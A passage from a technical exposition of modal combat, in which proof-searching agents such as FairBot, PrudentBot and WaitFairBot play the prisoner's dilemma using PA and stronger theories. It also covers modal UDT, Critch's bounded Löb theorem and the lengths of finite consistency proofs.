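| Prudent(99, 1000) | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

Prudent(0, 100) cooperates with Prudent(0, 1) because 100 and 1 are both greater than 0. It also cooperates with Prudent(99, 1000) because 100 is greater than 99 and 1000 is greater than 0.

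In the match between Prudent(0, 1) and Prudent(99, 1000), PA+1000 proves that Prudent(0, 1) defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 cannot prove that Prudent(99, 1000) does, because that would require proving that PA+99 is consistent. Prudent(0, 1) therefore defects from height 2 on. Prudent(99, 1000) cooperates up to height 99, because its cooperation test ignores everything below that height, and defects from height 100 on. PA+100 is the weakest theory in the tower that proves that both bots defect in this match.

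A small difference in the choice of proof systems is enough to prevent cooperation. Prudent(0, 1) and Prudent(1, 2) defect against each other because PA+1 does not prove its own consistency, although each cooperates with a copy of itself. Two programmers who each chose a pair of systems one step apart could therefore write programs that earn only 1 each against each other.

The best choice is therefore a weak system for the cooperation test and a strong one for the DefectBot test. The weak system makes it easy for others to prove that the agent defects against DefectBot, and the strong system lets the agent recognise more opponents that defect against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues recommend a much higher PA+n for the DefectBot test because it lets the agent cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe. For instance, PrudentBot defects against the agent with the rule p ↔ □□q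 (as noted in a comment under *is there only one fairbot*), but Prudent(0, 2) cooperates with it.

Raising the second number makes the agent's defection against CooperateBot harder to predict. Prudent(0, N) defects against CooperateBot only if PA+N is consistent, so predicting that defection takes PA+(N+1). The agent still earns 3 in that match, and its matches with FairBot and its own copy are unaffected. But an opponent that judged others by how they treat CooperateBot would need a stronger system as N grows.

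### An attempt to do without DefectBot

A commenter under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* found the choice of DefectBot as a test case "a little hacked". What an agent really needs to know is whether its opponent would defect if the agent itself defected. In reply, the post's author proposed the 2026 agent that came up earlier because it fails to cooperate with FairBot. Its rule can be written in two halves:

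p ↔ □(□p → q) ∧ □(□¬p → ¬q).

The second half is meant to replace the DefectBot test. FairBot should pass it, and CooperateBot should fail because it cooperates even if the agent provably defects.

But the agent defects against every opponent, not only FairBot. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove both p and ¬p. Suppose PA proves the two conditions in the rule. It can then prove that its own inconsistency would make the opponent both cooperate and defect, which is impossible. PA would thus prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. So the rule reduces to p ↔ □⊥ for every opponent.

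The heights for the matches with FairBot and with a copy are:

| Match | | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against FairBot | The 2026 agent | C | D | D |
| | FairBot | C | C | D |
| Against a copy | Each copy | C | D | D |

The author called the missing consistency assumption "fatal" to the proposal and thought it might explain why the original PrudentBot checks something in PA+1.

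The obvious repair is to copy PrudentBot and add ¬□⊥ as a hypothesis in the second half:

p ↔ □(□p → q) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → (□¬p → ¬q)).

The results for this repaired agent were calculated from the definitions and do not come from the post or its comments. The repair restores cooperation with FairBot and with a copy of itself, since both players now cooperate at every height. Unfortunately, the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot at every height.

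| Opponent | PrudentBot | The 2026 agent | The repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | D | D | D |
| CooperateBot | D | D | C |
| FairBot | C | D | C |
| A copy | C | D | C |

This is because the added half of the rule no longer excludes any opponent. Both halves begin with a box, so the repaired agent cooperates at height 0 against every opponent. PA therefore never proves that the agent defects unless PA is inconsistent. Under the hypothesis ¬□⊥, the condition "if PA proves that the agent defects" is always false, so the implication is true whatever the opponent does. Only the first half, the Payorian rule, has any effect, so the repaired agent is FairBot.

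DefectBot is a useful test case because PA proves that it defects. PA cannot prove this about an agent that defects only because its search has failed, so such an agent gains no information by testing how an opponent would respond to a proof of the agent's own defection. Testing the opponent's response to DefectBot shows whether the opponent ever responds to provable defection.

Theorem 4.10 rules out any other repair of this kind. The 2026 agent's rule mentions the agent's own move as well as its opponent's, which the definition of modal agents does not seem to allow. But Barasz and colleagues show in their Theorem 4.6 that if the agent's own move appears only inside boxes, there is always an equivalent rule that leaves it out. All such agents that mention no third party therefore have rank 0, and none of them can both cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot.

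The commenter who objected to DefectBot had proposed an agent called SharkBot, expecting it to cooperate with itself and FairBot and to defect against CooperateBot. The theorem excludes this combination too. SharkBot keeps the Payorian condition and adds that it must be *possible* that its provable defection would lead its opponent to defect, where "possible" means that PA does not prove the contrary. Taken literally, the rule is

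p ↔ □(□p → q) ∧ ¬□(□¬p ∧ q).

SharkBot does defect against CooperateBot, but it also defects against its own copy. It does even worse against FairBot. FairBot's move q is □p, so the first condition becomes □(□p → □p), which is trivially true. The second becomes ¬□□⊥, which means that PA+1 is consistent. SharkBot therefore cooperates, but PA cannot prove that it will, so FairBot defects.

| | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and above |
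|---|---|---|---|
| SharkBot | D | D | C |
| FairBot | C | D | D |

FairBot earns 3 and SharkBot earns 0. The original PrudentBot can't lose this way if PA is sound, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent actually cooperates. SharkBot's first condition requires only a proof that the opponent would cooperate if SharkBot provably cooperated.

Another commenter replied that translating "possible" as "not provably false" is not very faithful to the intention, and later suggested comparing proof lengths instead. The agent would look for a proof that it can obtain mutual cooperation, then search somewhat longer for a proof that it can defect while its opponent cooperates. If the longer search found nothing, it would cooperate. Because the longer search has a limit, the opponent would not need to assume that PA is consistent to check that the search fails. Theorem 4.10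 does not apply to such an agent, since □ expresses only that a proof exists, not how long it is. The commenter had not yet checked whether the idea works.

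## How far a stronger system can predict

PrudentBot needs two systems because PA+1 can prove that a search in PA fails, while PA cannot. A single system with its own consistency as an axiom would be simpler, but useless for predicting the defections of other agents that search in the same system. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in its general form: no theory that is sufficiently strong, consistent and axiomatizable (meaning that a computer can list its axioms) proves its own consistency. A theory that has its own consistency as an axiom proves it in one line, so it must be inconsistent.

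Löb's theorem shows where the contradiction comes from. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence σ that PA proves equivalent to "PA+σ is consistent", where PA+σ is PA with σ as an extra axiom. PA+σ is inconsistent exactly when PA proves ¬σ. PA therefore proves

¬σ ↔ □¬σ.

This is the equation for FairBot playing against its copy, with ¬σ in place of "FairBot cooperates". By Löb's theorem, PA proves ¬σ, so it refutes the new axiom σ.

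Since PA+σ proves every sentence, a FairBot that searched for proofs in it would cooperate with DefectBot and earn 0. If PrudentBot used PA+σ for its DefectBot test, every opponent would pass, and PrudentBot would act like FairBot.

PA+1 avoids this because its extra axiom is about PA, not PA+1. It can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but it can't prove the same of a FairBot that searches in PA+1. In general, PA+(k+1) is the first theory in the tower that proves that a FairBot searching in PA+k defects against DefectBot.

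### What FairBot gains and loses by searching in PA+1

An agent that searches for proofs in a system stronger than PA can find cooperation that PA cannot prove. One such case involves an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is consistent and PA proves that the other player cooperates. This opponent, described earlier as failing to cooperate with its own copy, is the simplest member (K = 0) of a family that Barasz and colleagues call WaitFairBot. Its match results here are calculated from the definitions.

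Let f be "FairBot cooperates" and w be "WaitFairBot₀ cooperates". If FairBot searches in PA, the equations are f ↔ □w and w ↔ ¬□⊥ ∧ □f. If it searches in PA+1, the first equation becomes f ↔ □(¬□⊥ → w), and the second stays the same.

| Match | | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot over PA | FairBot | C | D | D |
| | WaitFairBot₀ | D | C | D |
| FairBot over PA+1 | FairBot | C | C | C |
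| | WaitFairBot₀ | D | C | C |

In the first match, PA cannot prove that WaitFairBot₀ cooperates, because WaitFairBot₀ cooperates only if PA is consistent. FairBot therefore defects. WaitFairBot₀ then finds no proof that FairBot cooperates, so it also defects, and both earn 1.

In the second match, FairBot has the missing assumption as an axiom. Suppose PA proves f. Then it also proves □f, and from WaitFairBot₀'s rule it proves ¬□⊥ → w, the statement FairBot searches for. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □f → f, and by Löb's theorem it proves f. WaitFairBot₀ finds that proof and, since PA is consistent, cooperates too, so both earn 2.

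But the stronger search costs FairBot its cooperation with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot over PA+1 does defect against DefectBot, but proving this requires the consistency of PA+1, so it fails PrudentBot's test. The heights, again calculated from the definitions, are:

| | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 and above |
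|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | C | C | D | D |
| FairBot over PA+1 | C | C | C | D |

PrudentBot defects from height 2 on. FairBot's search then fails too, so FairBot defects from height 3 on and both earn 1. Searching in PA+1 therefore earns FairBot one point more against WaitFairBot₀ but one point less against PrudentBot.

A PrudentBot that runs its DefectBot test in PA+2 would cooperate with FairBot over PA+1. More generally, Prudent(a, b), whose DefectBot test uses PA+b, cooperates with FairBot over PA+k exactly when b is greater than k.

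Raising b does not help PrudentBot cooperate with WaitFairBot₀, because WaitFairBot₀ already passes the DefectBot test in PA. Against DefectBot, WaitFairBot₀'s rule for cooperating becomes ¬□⊥ ∧ □⊥, a contradiction, so PA proves that it defects. WaitFairBot₀ fails the cooperation test instead, so Prudent(0, b) does not cooperate with it for any b. Prudent(1, 2) does cooperate with WaitFairBot₀, but Prudent(1, 2) and the ordinary Prudent(0, 1) defect against each other. The advice to keep the cooperation test weak therefore has a drawback if opponents like WaitFairBot₀ are common.

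### Opponents that look like DefectBot for a long time

For general K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates if and only if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates. Barasz and colleagues write the rule, with q for "the opponent cooperates", as

p ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → q).

The first half is false at heights 0 to K, so WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone there, as DefectBot does. Its move depends on the opponent only at heights above K. FairBot over PA+k cooperates with WaitFairBot_K when k is greater than K, because the search in PA+k skips all the heights at which WaitFairBot_K always defects. When k is K or less, both defect.

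One can therefore find a FairBot that cooperates with any given WaitFairBot_K, but Barasz and colleagues state that no single modal agent that defects against DefectBot works for every K, since each one fails to reach mutual cooperation once K is large enough. They left out the full proof because it had grown too long, and sketched it in a footnote. The main step is short if one uses heights.

Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. X's move in that match eventually becomes constant, so for some number n, X defects against DefectBot at every height above n. Choose K greater than n.

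1. At heights 0 to K, WaitFairBot_K defects against X and against every third party, as DefectBot does.
2. X's move at any height depends only on what its opponent does at lower heights. At height K, X therefore makes the same move against WaitFairBot_K as against DefectBot, and defects.
3. WaitFairBot_K's search in PA+K succeeds at a height above K only if X cooperates at every lower height from K up. X defects at height K, so the search fails at every height above K.
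4. WaitFairBot_K therefore defects at all heights.

The footnote is meant to show that X also defects. This follows if X has rank 0, because X then considers only its own match, and an opponent that defects at every height is no different from DefectBot. But it can fail if X also considers how its opponent plays against third parties. For example, let X cooperate unless PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. PA proves that DefectBot does, so X defects against DefectBot. But WaitFairBot_K cooperates with CooperateBot as long as PA+K is consistent, so PA cannot prove that it defects. X therefore cooperates with WaitFairBot_K and earns 0, while WaitFairBot_K defects and earns 3. The claim about mutual cooperation still holds, but some agents are exploited as well as failing to achieve it.

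Barasz and colleagues present WaitFairBot as an obstacle to defining a best modal agent. Another is that an opponent can reward or punish almost any feature of an agent's behaviour. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot. WaitFairBot_K, by contrast, is willing to cooperate with any agent that provably cooperates with it, and agents fail with it only because their predictive power is finite. CooperateBot gets WaitFairBot_K's cooperation for every K, but it earns 0 against DefectBot.

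An agent outside the class of modal agents could escape the limit. Let PA+ω be the theory that contains the axioms of every PA+n. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+ω is not a modal agent, because no single modal formula can express provability in infinitely many theories. It has the axiom it needs for each WaitFairBot_K, so the Löb argument for K = 0 also works for every other K, and both agents cooperate. This FairBot still defects against DefectBot, provided that PA+ω is consistent. But no PA+n can prove that PA+ω is consistent, so none can prove that this FairBot defects against DefectBot. Every Prudent(a, b) therefore defects against it, however large b is.

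### Decision problems that contain a predictor

Higher systems also have limits when the agent faces a decision problem instead of an opponent. *Modal UDT*, named after updateless decision theory, is a formal agent for such problems. For each possible payoff, from best to worst, it goes through the possible actions in a fixed order and searches for a proof that taking the action leads to that payoff. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof, or a default action if it finds none.

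If the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, the agent needs only a strong enough proof search. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* points out that some PA+n settles the payoff of each action, so the agent can search in that theory. It will find a proof for the best available payoff. It cannot find one for a higher payoff first, because it would then act on that proof and, if PA+n is sound, receive more than the best payoff available.

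No fixed n is enough for every problem of this kind, however. Suppose action α pays 10 if PA+n is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action β always pays 5. An agent that searches in PA+n cannot prove that α pays 10, so it settles for β, whereas an agent that searches in PA+(n+1) takes α. (This example is also calculated from the definitions.)

A problem becomes harder if its payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's action. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers an "escalating" version of the agent, whose first search uses PA+1, whose second uses PA+2, and so on. Later searches can then use the fact that the systems of earlier searches are consistent. The predictor searches in PA+m for a proof of what the agent will do, where m is larger than the number of searches the agent makes. The post tests a conjecture with two parts:

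- The predictor is correct, meaning that if the agent takes an action, PA+m proves that it does.
- The agent chooses whatever would be best if the predictor is correct.

Both parts turn out to be false. The counterexamples use m = 100 and two actions, α and β:

| | α pays, if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β | α pays, if there is no such proof | β pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem | 10 | 0 | 5 |
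| Second problem | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In the first problem, the agent first looks for a proof that α leads to 10. If it found one, it would take α. But α leads to 10 only if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, so PA+100 would have proved something false. If PA+100 is sound, the agent therefore finds no such proof. It also finds no proof that β leads to 10 or that α leads to 5. It then finds the obvious proof that β leads to 5 and takes β.

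PA+100 cannot prove that the agent takes β, though. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows this with a model, corresponding to height 100, in which all the axioms of PA+100 hold but PA+100 is inconsistent. In that model PA+100 "proves" everything, including that the agent takes β, and PA can verify this. PA therefore proves that α leads to 10, and the agent takes α. Since PA+100 cannot rule out this case, it cannot prove that the agent takes β.

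Working out the other heights shows how much stronger the predictor would have to be:

| | Heights 0 to 100 | Height 101 | Height 102 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a PA+100 proof that the agent takes β? | yes | no | no |
| The agent's action | α | α | β |

At height 101, PA+100 is consistent, but the agent's searches depend on lower heights, where α still paid 10. The agent switches to β only at height 102, so PA+102 is the first theory in the tower that predicts its action. Someone outside the problem can use PA+102 to predict the action correctly. Giving PA+102 to the predictor inside the problem does not help, because α's payoff then depends on proofs in PA+102, and the first theory that predicts the agent's action becomes PA+104.

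In the second problem, the predictor is right and the agent chooses badly. To prove that α leads to 10, the agent would have to prove that PA+100 has no proof that the agent takes β. This would show that PA+100 is consistent, which the low theories the agent searches in cannot prove. The agent therefore takes β, PA+100 correctly predicts this, and the agent earns 5. An agent that always takes α earns 10, since a sound PA+100 does not prove that this agent takes β. By the method of heights, modal UDT would also earn 10 if it ran its first search in PA+101. The agent needs the higher system here because it has to predict the predictor.

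The post suggests a predictor that uses PA together with all true Π1 sentences. The statement that a given proof search fails is a Π1 sentence, since it means that no number codes the proof, so the predictor would have such a statement as an axiom for each of the agent's failed searches. It could verify the successful searches by checking the proofs, and so derive the agent's action. However, no program can list the axioms of this theory, since such a list could be used to decide which programs never halt.

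A commenter under the post asked how many different actions a predictor can reward. Suppose there are N actions and N problems, and the agent wins each problem if and only if PA+M proves that it takes one particular action. If M is 0, a modal agent can win only one problem, because at height 0 all its searches succeed and it takes the same action in every problem. The commenter thought that at most m+1 actions are possible if PA+m is inconsistent, so some agent can win all N problems exactly when M ≥ N−1.

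A check with heights does not support this bound for agents that search only for proofs about their actions and payoffs. At heights 0 to M, PA+M proves everything, so all N problems give the reward whatever the agent does. The agent's action at height M depends only on lower heights, where the problems are indistinguishable, so it is the same in every problem. PA+M can therefore prove that the agent takes the rewarded action in at most one problem, however large M is. An agent that could read the rewarded action from each problem's description would win all N problems, even if M were 0.

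### An agent with a weak and a strong system

PrudentBot uses its stronger system to ask how the opponent treats DefectBot. The agent in *Yet more modal combat* also has two systems, a weak one W and a strong one S, but considers only its own match. The post's reason is that a real opponent might notice that it is suddenly facing DefectBot and react to the anomaly instead of playing as usual. The agent follows the first of these rules that applies:

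1. If W proves that the opponent cooperates, it defects.
2. If S proves that the opponent cooperates, it cooperates.
3. Otherwise it defects.

A commenter called it EsotericBot, because it cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation is not obvious. With PA as W and PA+1 as S, its rule is

p ↔ ¬□q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → q).

The heights of its matches, calculated from this rule, are:

| Opponent | EsotericBot at height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and above | EsotericBot earns |
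|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D | D | D | 3 |
| DefectBot | D | C | D | 1 |
| A copy | D | C | C | 2 |
| FairBot | D | D | D | 1 |
| PrudentBot | D | D | D | 1 |

EsotericBot cooperates with its copy because PA+1 can prove that the copy cooperates, but PA cannot. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that the copy cooperates, and both would defect. Their cooperation therefore depends on PA's consistency. PA alone proves that EsotericBot defects against CooperateBot, which is an advantage over PrudentBot, whose defection takes PA+2 to predict.

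The post also claims that EsotericBot cooperates with some FairBots. Theorem 4.10 excludes the ordinary FairBot, because EsotericBot has rank 0 and defects against CooperateBot. One commenter gave a more direct explanation, that a FairBot over PA cannot prove that EsotericBot's first search fails. Another concluded that any FairBot that EsotericBot cooperates with must use a theory that proves the consistency of W. This leaves open whether EsotericBot would cooperate with a FairBot that uses such a theory.

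If searches are unlimited, EsotericBot defects against every FairBot, whatever theory the FairBot searches in. A FairBot cooperates only if a certain proof exists, and even very weak theories can check a given proof. One such theory is intuitionistic Robinson arithmetic, which lacks induction and which the post suggests as a possible W. So if a FairBot cooperates, W proves that it does, and EsotericBot defects by its first rule. If the FairBot defects, a sound S cannot prove that it cooperates, and EsotericBot defects by its third rule. PrudentBot also cooperates exactly when certain proofs exist, so EsotericBot defects against it for the same reason.

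The post is right that EsotericBot becomes a FairBot if W proves nothing, and that it then cooperates with other FairBots. For EsotericBot to keep cooperating with them and still exploit CooperateBot, W would have to prove that CooperateBot cooperates but be unable to check the proof a FairBot has found. A limit on proof length might achieve this.

The claim that EsotericBot cooperates with "similar designs" also needs a restriction. The post argues that if each agent's S can prove that the other's W finds nothing, the match reduces to one between two FairBots. But W may find something. For example, a version that uses PA and PA+5 and a version that uses PA+1 and PA+5 cannot both cooperate. If they did, the first version would cooperate because its search in PA fails and its search in PA+5 succeeds. PA+1 can verify the successful search. It can also prove that the search in PA fails, because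 the second version would defect if PA were inconsistent, so a PA proof that it cooperates would amount to a proof that PA is consistent. PA+1 would therefore prove that the first version cooperates, and the second version would defect by its first rule.

The heights confirm that both versions defect. Among versions that use theories from the tower, two EsotericBots cooperate only if they have the same W, although each may use any higher theory as its S. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they search in different theories, but EsotericBot also needs its search in the weaker theory, W, to fail. If W is slightly stronger, that search can succeed in proving that the other version cooperates, and cooperation is then lost.

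## Limited proof searches replace the assumption with a larger budget

Unlike the idealised agents so far, a real program has to stop searching for proofs eventually. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied FairBot_k, which appeared earlier as DUPOC. It cooperates if and only if PA has a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent cooperates with it. If □ₖφ means "PA has a proof of φ with at most k characters", the rule is p ↔ □ₖq.

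FairBot_k always halts, so when it plays another program that halts, PA can prove what both do by tracing the computation step by step. Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate only if a proof of cooperation fits into k characters. This seems impossible, because tracing the computation means following a search through every string of up to k characters, and the record of that search is far longer than k characters. At first, none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whom Critch asked gave a valid argument for cooperation.

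Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate if k is large enough. If k is very small, FairBot_k defects against its copy, and even against CooperateBot, because no relevant proof is short enough.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

Critch's proof depends on the lengths of certain proofs, so notation matters. In ordinary PA, the number k is written as 0 with k successor symbols in front, so a sentence that mentions k in this form is longer than k characters. Critch therefore uses binary numerals, which take about lg k characters (the logarithm to base 2), and allows proofs to introduce abbreviations.

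A proof that another proof exists also has a length. Let E(n) be a bound on this length, so that if φ has a proof of n characters, PA can prove □ₙφ in at most E(n) characters. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in proof systems designed for easy checking.

The bounded version of Löb's theorem is about a statement p(k) that depends on a number k, and a computable length limit f(k). The limit has to grow fast enough that, for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of E(c·lg k). The theorem is then:

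If PA proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)", there is a threshold k̂ such that PA proves "for every k greater than k̂, p(k)".

The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem while tracking proof lengths. It uses a limit g(k) that grows faster than lg k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k).

1. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
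2. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. PA can prove that it does in E(g(k)) characters. Combining this with the proof of ψ(k) gives a proof of p(k), whose length is about g(k) + E(g(k)) plus a multiple of lg k. For large k this is less than f(k).
3. By the assumption of the theorem, p(k) is then true. So PA proves, for all large k, that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k). This is equivalent to ψ(k).
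4. Step 3 gives one proof of fixed length that covers all large k. Substituting a particular k adds only about lg k characters, so for large k the resulting proof of ψ(k) is shorter than g(k).
5. By step 3, p(k) follows.

The theorem is about all large k together because of step 4. For a single k, there would be no reason to expect the proof of ψ(k) to fit within the limit.

To apply the theorem, let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) be k. FairBot_k cooperates whenever it finds a proof, so PA proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k. The growth condition holds if E(n) is proportional to n, or even if it is n¹⁰. It would fail if E(n) were exponential, since E(c·lg k) would then be a power of k. As with unlimited FairBots, the argument does not depend on showing that a search fails, so it does not assume that PA is consistent.

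PA also has to prove the length comparisons in steps 2 and 4, because their truth alone is not enough. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) counts establishing this "internal domination" for a specific proof system as part of an open problem.

### Different programs and unequal budgets

Critch extends the result to programs with different source code and different budgets. Suppose A_m, with budget m, plays B_n, with budget n. The source code of B_n contains the number n, so a proof about B_n normally has to include n, which takes about lg n characters. If n has more than m digits, A_m cannot write down the sentence it has to prove.

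Critch's solution is to let the limit on proof length grow with ℓ, the length of the opponent's code. An agent A_k is G-fair if PA proves that A_k cooperates whenever there is a proof, at most k + G(ℓ) characters long, that its opponent cooperates. By the robust cooperation theorem, for any two G-fair agents A_k and B_k, there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate whenever m and n are both greater than r.

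The theorem requires G(ℓ) to exceed 6f(2^ℓ) for some function f that satisfies the growth condition above but grows more slowly than k. If E(n) is proportional to n, f(k) can be (lg k)², which makes f(2^ℓ) equal to ℓ², so an allowance of 7ℓ² is enough. For an opponent with 1,000 characters of code, that is 7 million extra characters. The theorem does not specify how large r is.

A FairBot is G-fair and also defects when it finds no proof. An agent needs the second property to be unexploitable. CooperateBot, for example, is G-fair but exploitable, since it cooperates whether or not there is a proof. The journal version of Critch's paper, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019), therefore stresses agents that use proofs as an unexploitable criterion for cooperating.

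If one FairBot's budget is too small to find the proof, that FairBot defects. The other then finds no proof that the first cooperates, unless PA proves something false, so it defects as well. Both earn 1 instead of 2, but neither exploits the other.

### Proving that a limited search fails

Limited searches change what PA can prove about defection. PA has a short proof that DefectBot defects, so a proof of at most k characters that DefectBot cooperates would give a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than k characters. Conversely, a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k characters would give a proof of at most k characters that DefectBot cooperates. Apart from this small difference in length, "FairBot_k defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to ¬□ₖ⊥, the statement that PA cannot prove a contradiction in k characters or fewer.

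Logicians call ¬□ₖ⊥ a finite consistency statement. Unlike ¬□⊥, it is about finitely many strings. If it is true, PA can prove it by checking every string of up to k characters and confirming that none proves a contradiction. But as Freund and Pakhomov (2017) point out in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, the number of strings is exponential in k. With an alphabet of only two symbols and a k of one million, there are more than 10^301,000.

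Much shorter proofs exist. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews the known bounds, several of which Pudlák proved in the 1980s. PA has a proof of ¬□ₙ⊥ whose length in characters is at most polynomial in n, meaning at most a constant times a fixed power of n. The bound is linear for theories that have finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences, if proofs may use a rule for naming an object that is known to exist. That result does not cover PA, which has infinitely many axioms because of induction.

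The short proofs use definitions of truth. The usual argument for PA's consistency is that its axioms are true and that true axioms yield only truths. PA cannot carry out this argument for all proofs at once because it cannot define truth for all sentences of arithmetic. But a proof of at most n characters contains only formulas of limited complexity, and PA can define truth for those. For each n, PA can therefore prove that every line of such a proof is true, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction.

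Finite consistency statements still have no very short proofs in PA. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that, for some positive ε, a proof of ¬□ₙ⊥ needs at least n^ε characters. *Goedel's Second* (Friedman 2017) reconstructs the argument, which is Gödel's with a count of characters added. Suppose PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most k characters, and let f(k) be a length such that PA can confirm any proof of at most f(k) characters with a proof of k characters. Now take a sentence A that is equivalent to "PA has no proof of A with at most f(k) characters". If A had such a proof, PA could confirm within k characters that the proof exists. PA could also derive from A that no such proof exists, and so would prove a contradiction within about k characters. So A has no proof of at most f(k) characters. PA can derive A from ¬□ₖ⊥ with negligible extra length, so ¬□ₖ⊥ has no proof that short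 either.

The bound depends on how much work it takes to confirm a proof. In his 1979 estimate, Friedman took this work to be quadratic and counted it twice, which gave a lower bound of about n^(1/4). Counting it once, as in the reconstructed argument, gives n^(1/2), and Friedman now thinks the work is much closer to linear. *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent* (Urquhart 2018) cites a stronger bound of the order of n/(log n)², which Pudlák published in 1987. According to Pudlák's survey, this bound is for proofs that may use the naming rule.

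When searches are limited, PA can therefore prove that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, if this is true and the proof is allowed to be long enough. PA+1 can prove it in fewer characters, about lg k plus a fixed number, because it has ¬□⊥ as an axiom and can substitute k into the general statement that no number codes a proof of a contradiction.

A proof in PA+1 can be far shorter than a proof of the same statement in PA. In an exchange with Friedman on a mailing list for logicians, Chow asked how long a proof must be to show that PA has no contradiction of fewer than 2^1000 characters (*Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, 2018). By Pudlák's lower bound, a proof in PA takes on the order of 2^980 characters, too many for anyone to write down. A proof in PA+1 needs only a fixed number of characters plus the thousand or so digits of the limit.

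### Limited searches in stronger theories

If an opponent searches for proofs in PA+1 and stops at k characters, PA can still prove that the search fails, by checking every case, but nobody knows whether PA has a proof of polynomial length. Pudlák conjectures that whenever a theory T proves the consistency of S, S has no polynomial-length proofs of T's finite consistency statements. Proving this conjecture would be extremely difficult, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP.

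If Pudlák is right, each step up the tower of theories still matters to limited agents. An agent that searches in PA can predict the failure of a search in PA with little computation, but it needs much more to predict the failure of an equally long search in PA+1.

Some axioms that PA cannot prove do not require such long proofs. Freund and Pakhomov consider slow consistency, an axiom weaker than ¬□⊥. It states that the fragment of PA indexed by x is consistent for every number x at which a particular computation halts. The computation takes so long that PA cannot prove that it halts for every x. PA does not prove slow consistency, but it has proofs of length polynomial in n that PA with slow consistency added has no proof of a contradiction of up to n characters. An agent in PA could therefore use a relatively short proof to predict that a limited FairBot using this stronger theory will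 defect against DefectBot.

### A PrudentBot with two budgets

Critch expects the other modal agents to have limited versions too, but does not work out PrudentBot. The following version is derived from the definitions. PrudentBot(k, K) cooperates with X if and only if

- PA proves in at most k characters that X cooperates with PrudentBot(k, K), and
- PA proves in at most K characters that X defects against DefectBot.

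The unlimited PrudentBot had to run its DefectBot test in PA+1 because PA cannot prove that FairBot's search fails. With limited searches, both tests use PA, but K has to be larger than k. For FairBot_k to pass the DefectBot test, K must be at least the length of the shortest proof that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot. By Pudlák's upper bound, some power of k is enough. The same K lets a copy of PrudentBot(k, K) pass the test, because the copy defects against DefectBot whenever its cooperation test, which is limited to k characters, finds no proof.

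It is less obvious that the cooperation test can succeed within k characters. To prove that a copy will cooperate, PrudentBot has to prove that the copy's DefectBot test succeeds, and the proof found by that test could be far longer than k characters. But PA only needs to prove that such a proof exists, which follows from a short argument covering every k. If PA has a contradiction of at most k characters, every statement has a proof not much longer than k characters. Otherwise, checking every candidate is itself the required proof. If K is exponential in k, the DefectBot test succeeds either way. PA can prove this without determining which case holds, and the bounded Löb theorem then gives cooperation for large k.

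For K to be only polynomial in k, PA would have to prove in general that Pudlák's shorter proofs exist. This should be possible, since a single procedure produces them all.

It is unclear whether K could equal k. Friedman's argument gives a lower bound slightly below k, and Pudlák's upper bound is a polynomial that may be larger than k. A programmer who wants to be sure of cooperation should therefore choose a larger K.

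The numbers in the next table are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that the shortest PA proof that a search with a budget of n characters fails is n² characters long, and that 10⁶ characters are enough for the proofs of cooperation. FairBot has a budget of 10⁶ characters, and PrudentBot has two budgets, 10⁶ and 10¹³ characters.

| What one wants to prove | Weakest theory if searches are unlimited | Length of a PA proof if searches are limited |
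|---|---|---|
| Two FairBots cooperate | PA | less than 10⁶ |
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | PA+1 | 10¹² |
| PrudentBot defects against DefectBot | PA+1 | 10¹² |
| PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot | PA+2 | 10²⁶ |

PrudentBot's second budget of 10¹³ characters is enough to recognise FairBot and a copy of itself. The last row is much larger because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot when its search of 10¹³ characters fails, and proving that it defects takes the square of that length, 10²⁶ characters.

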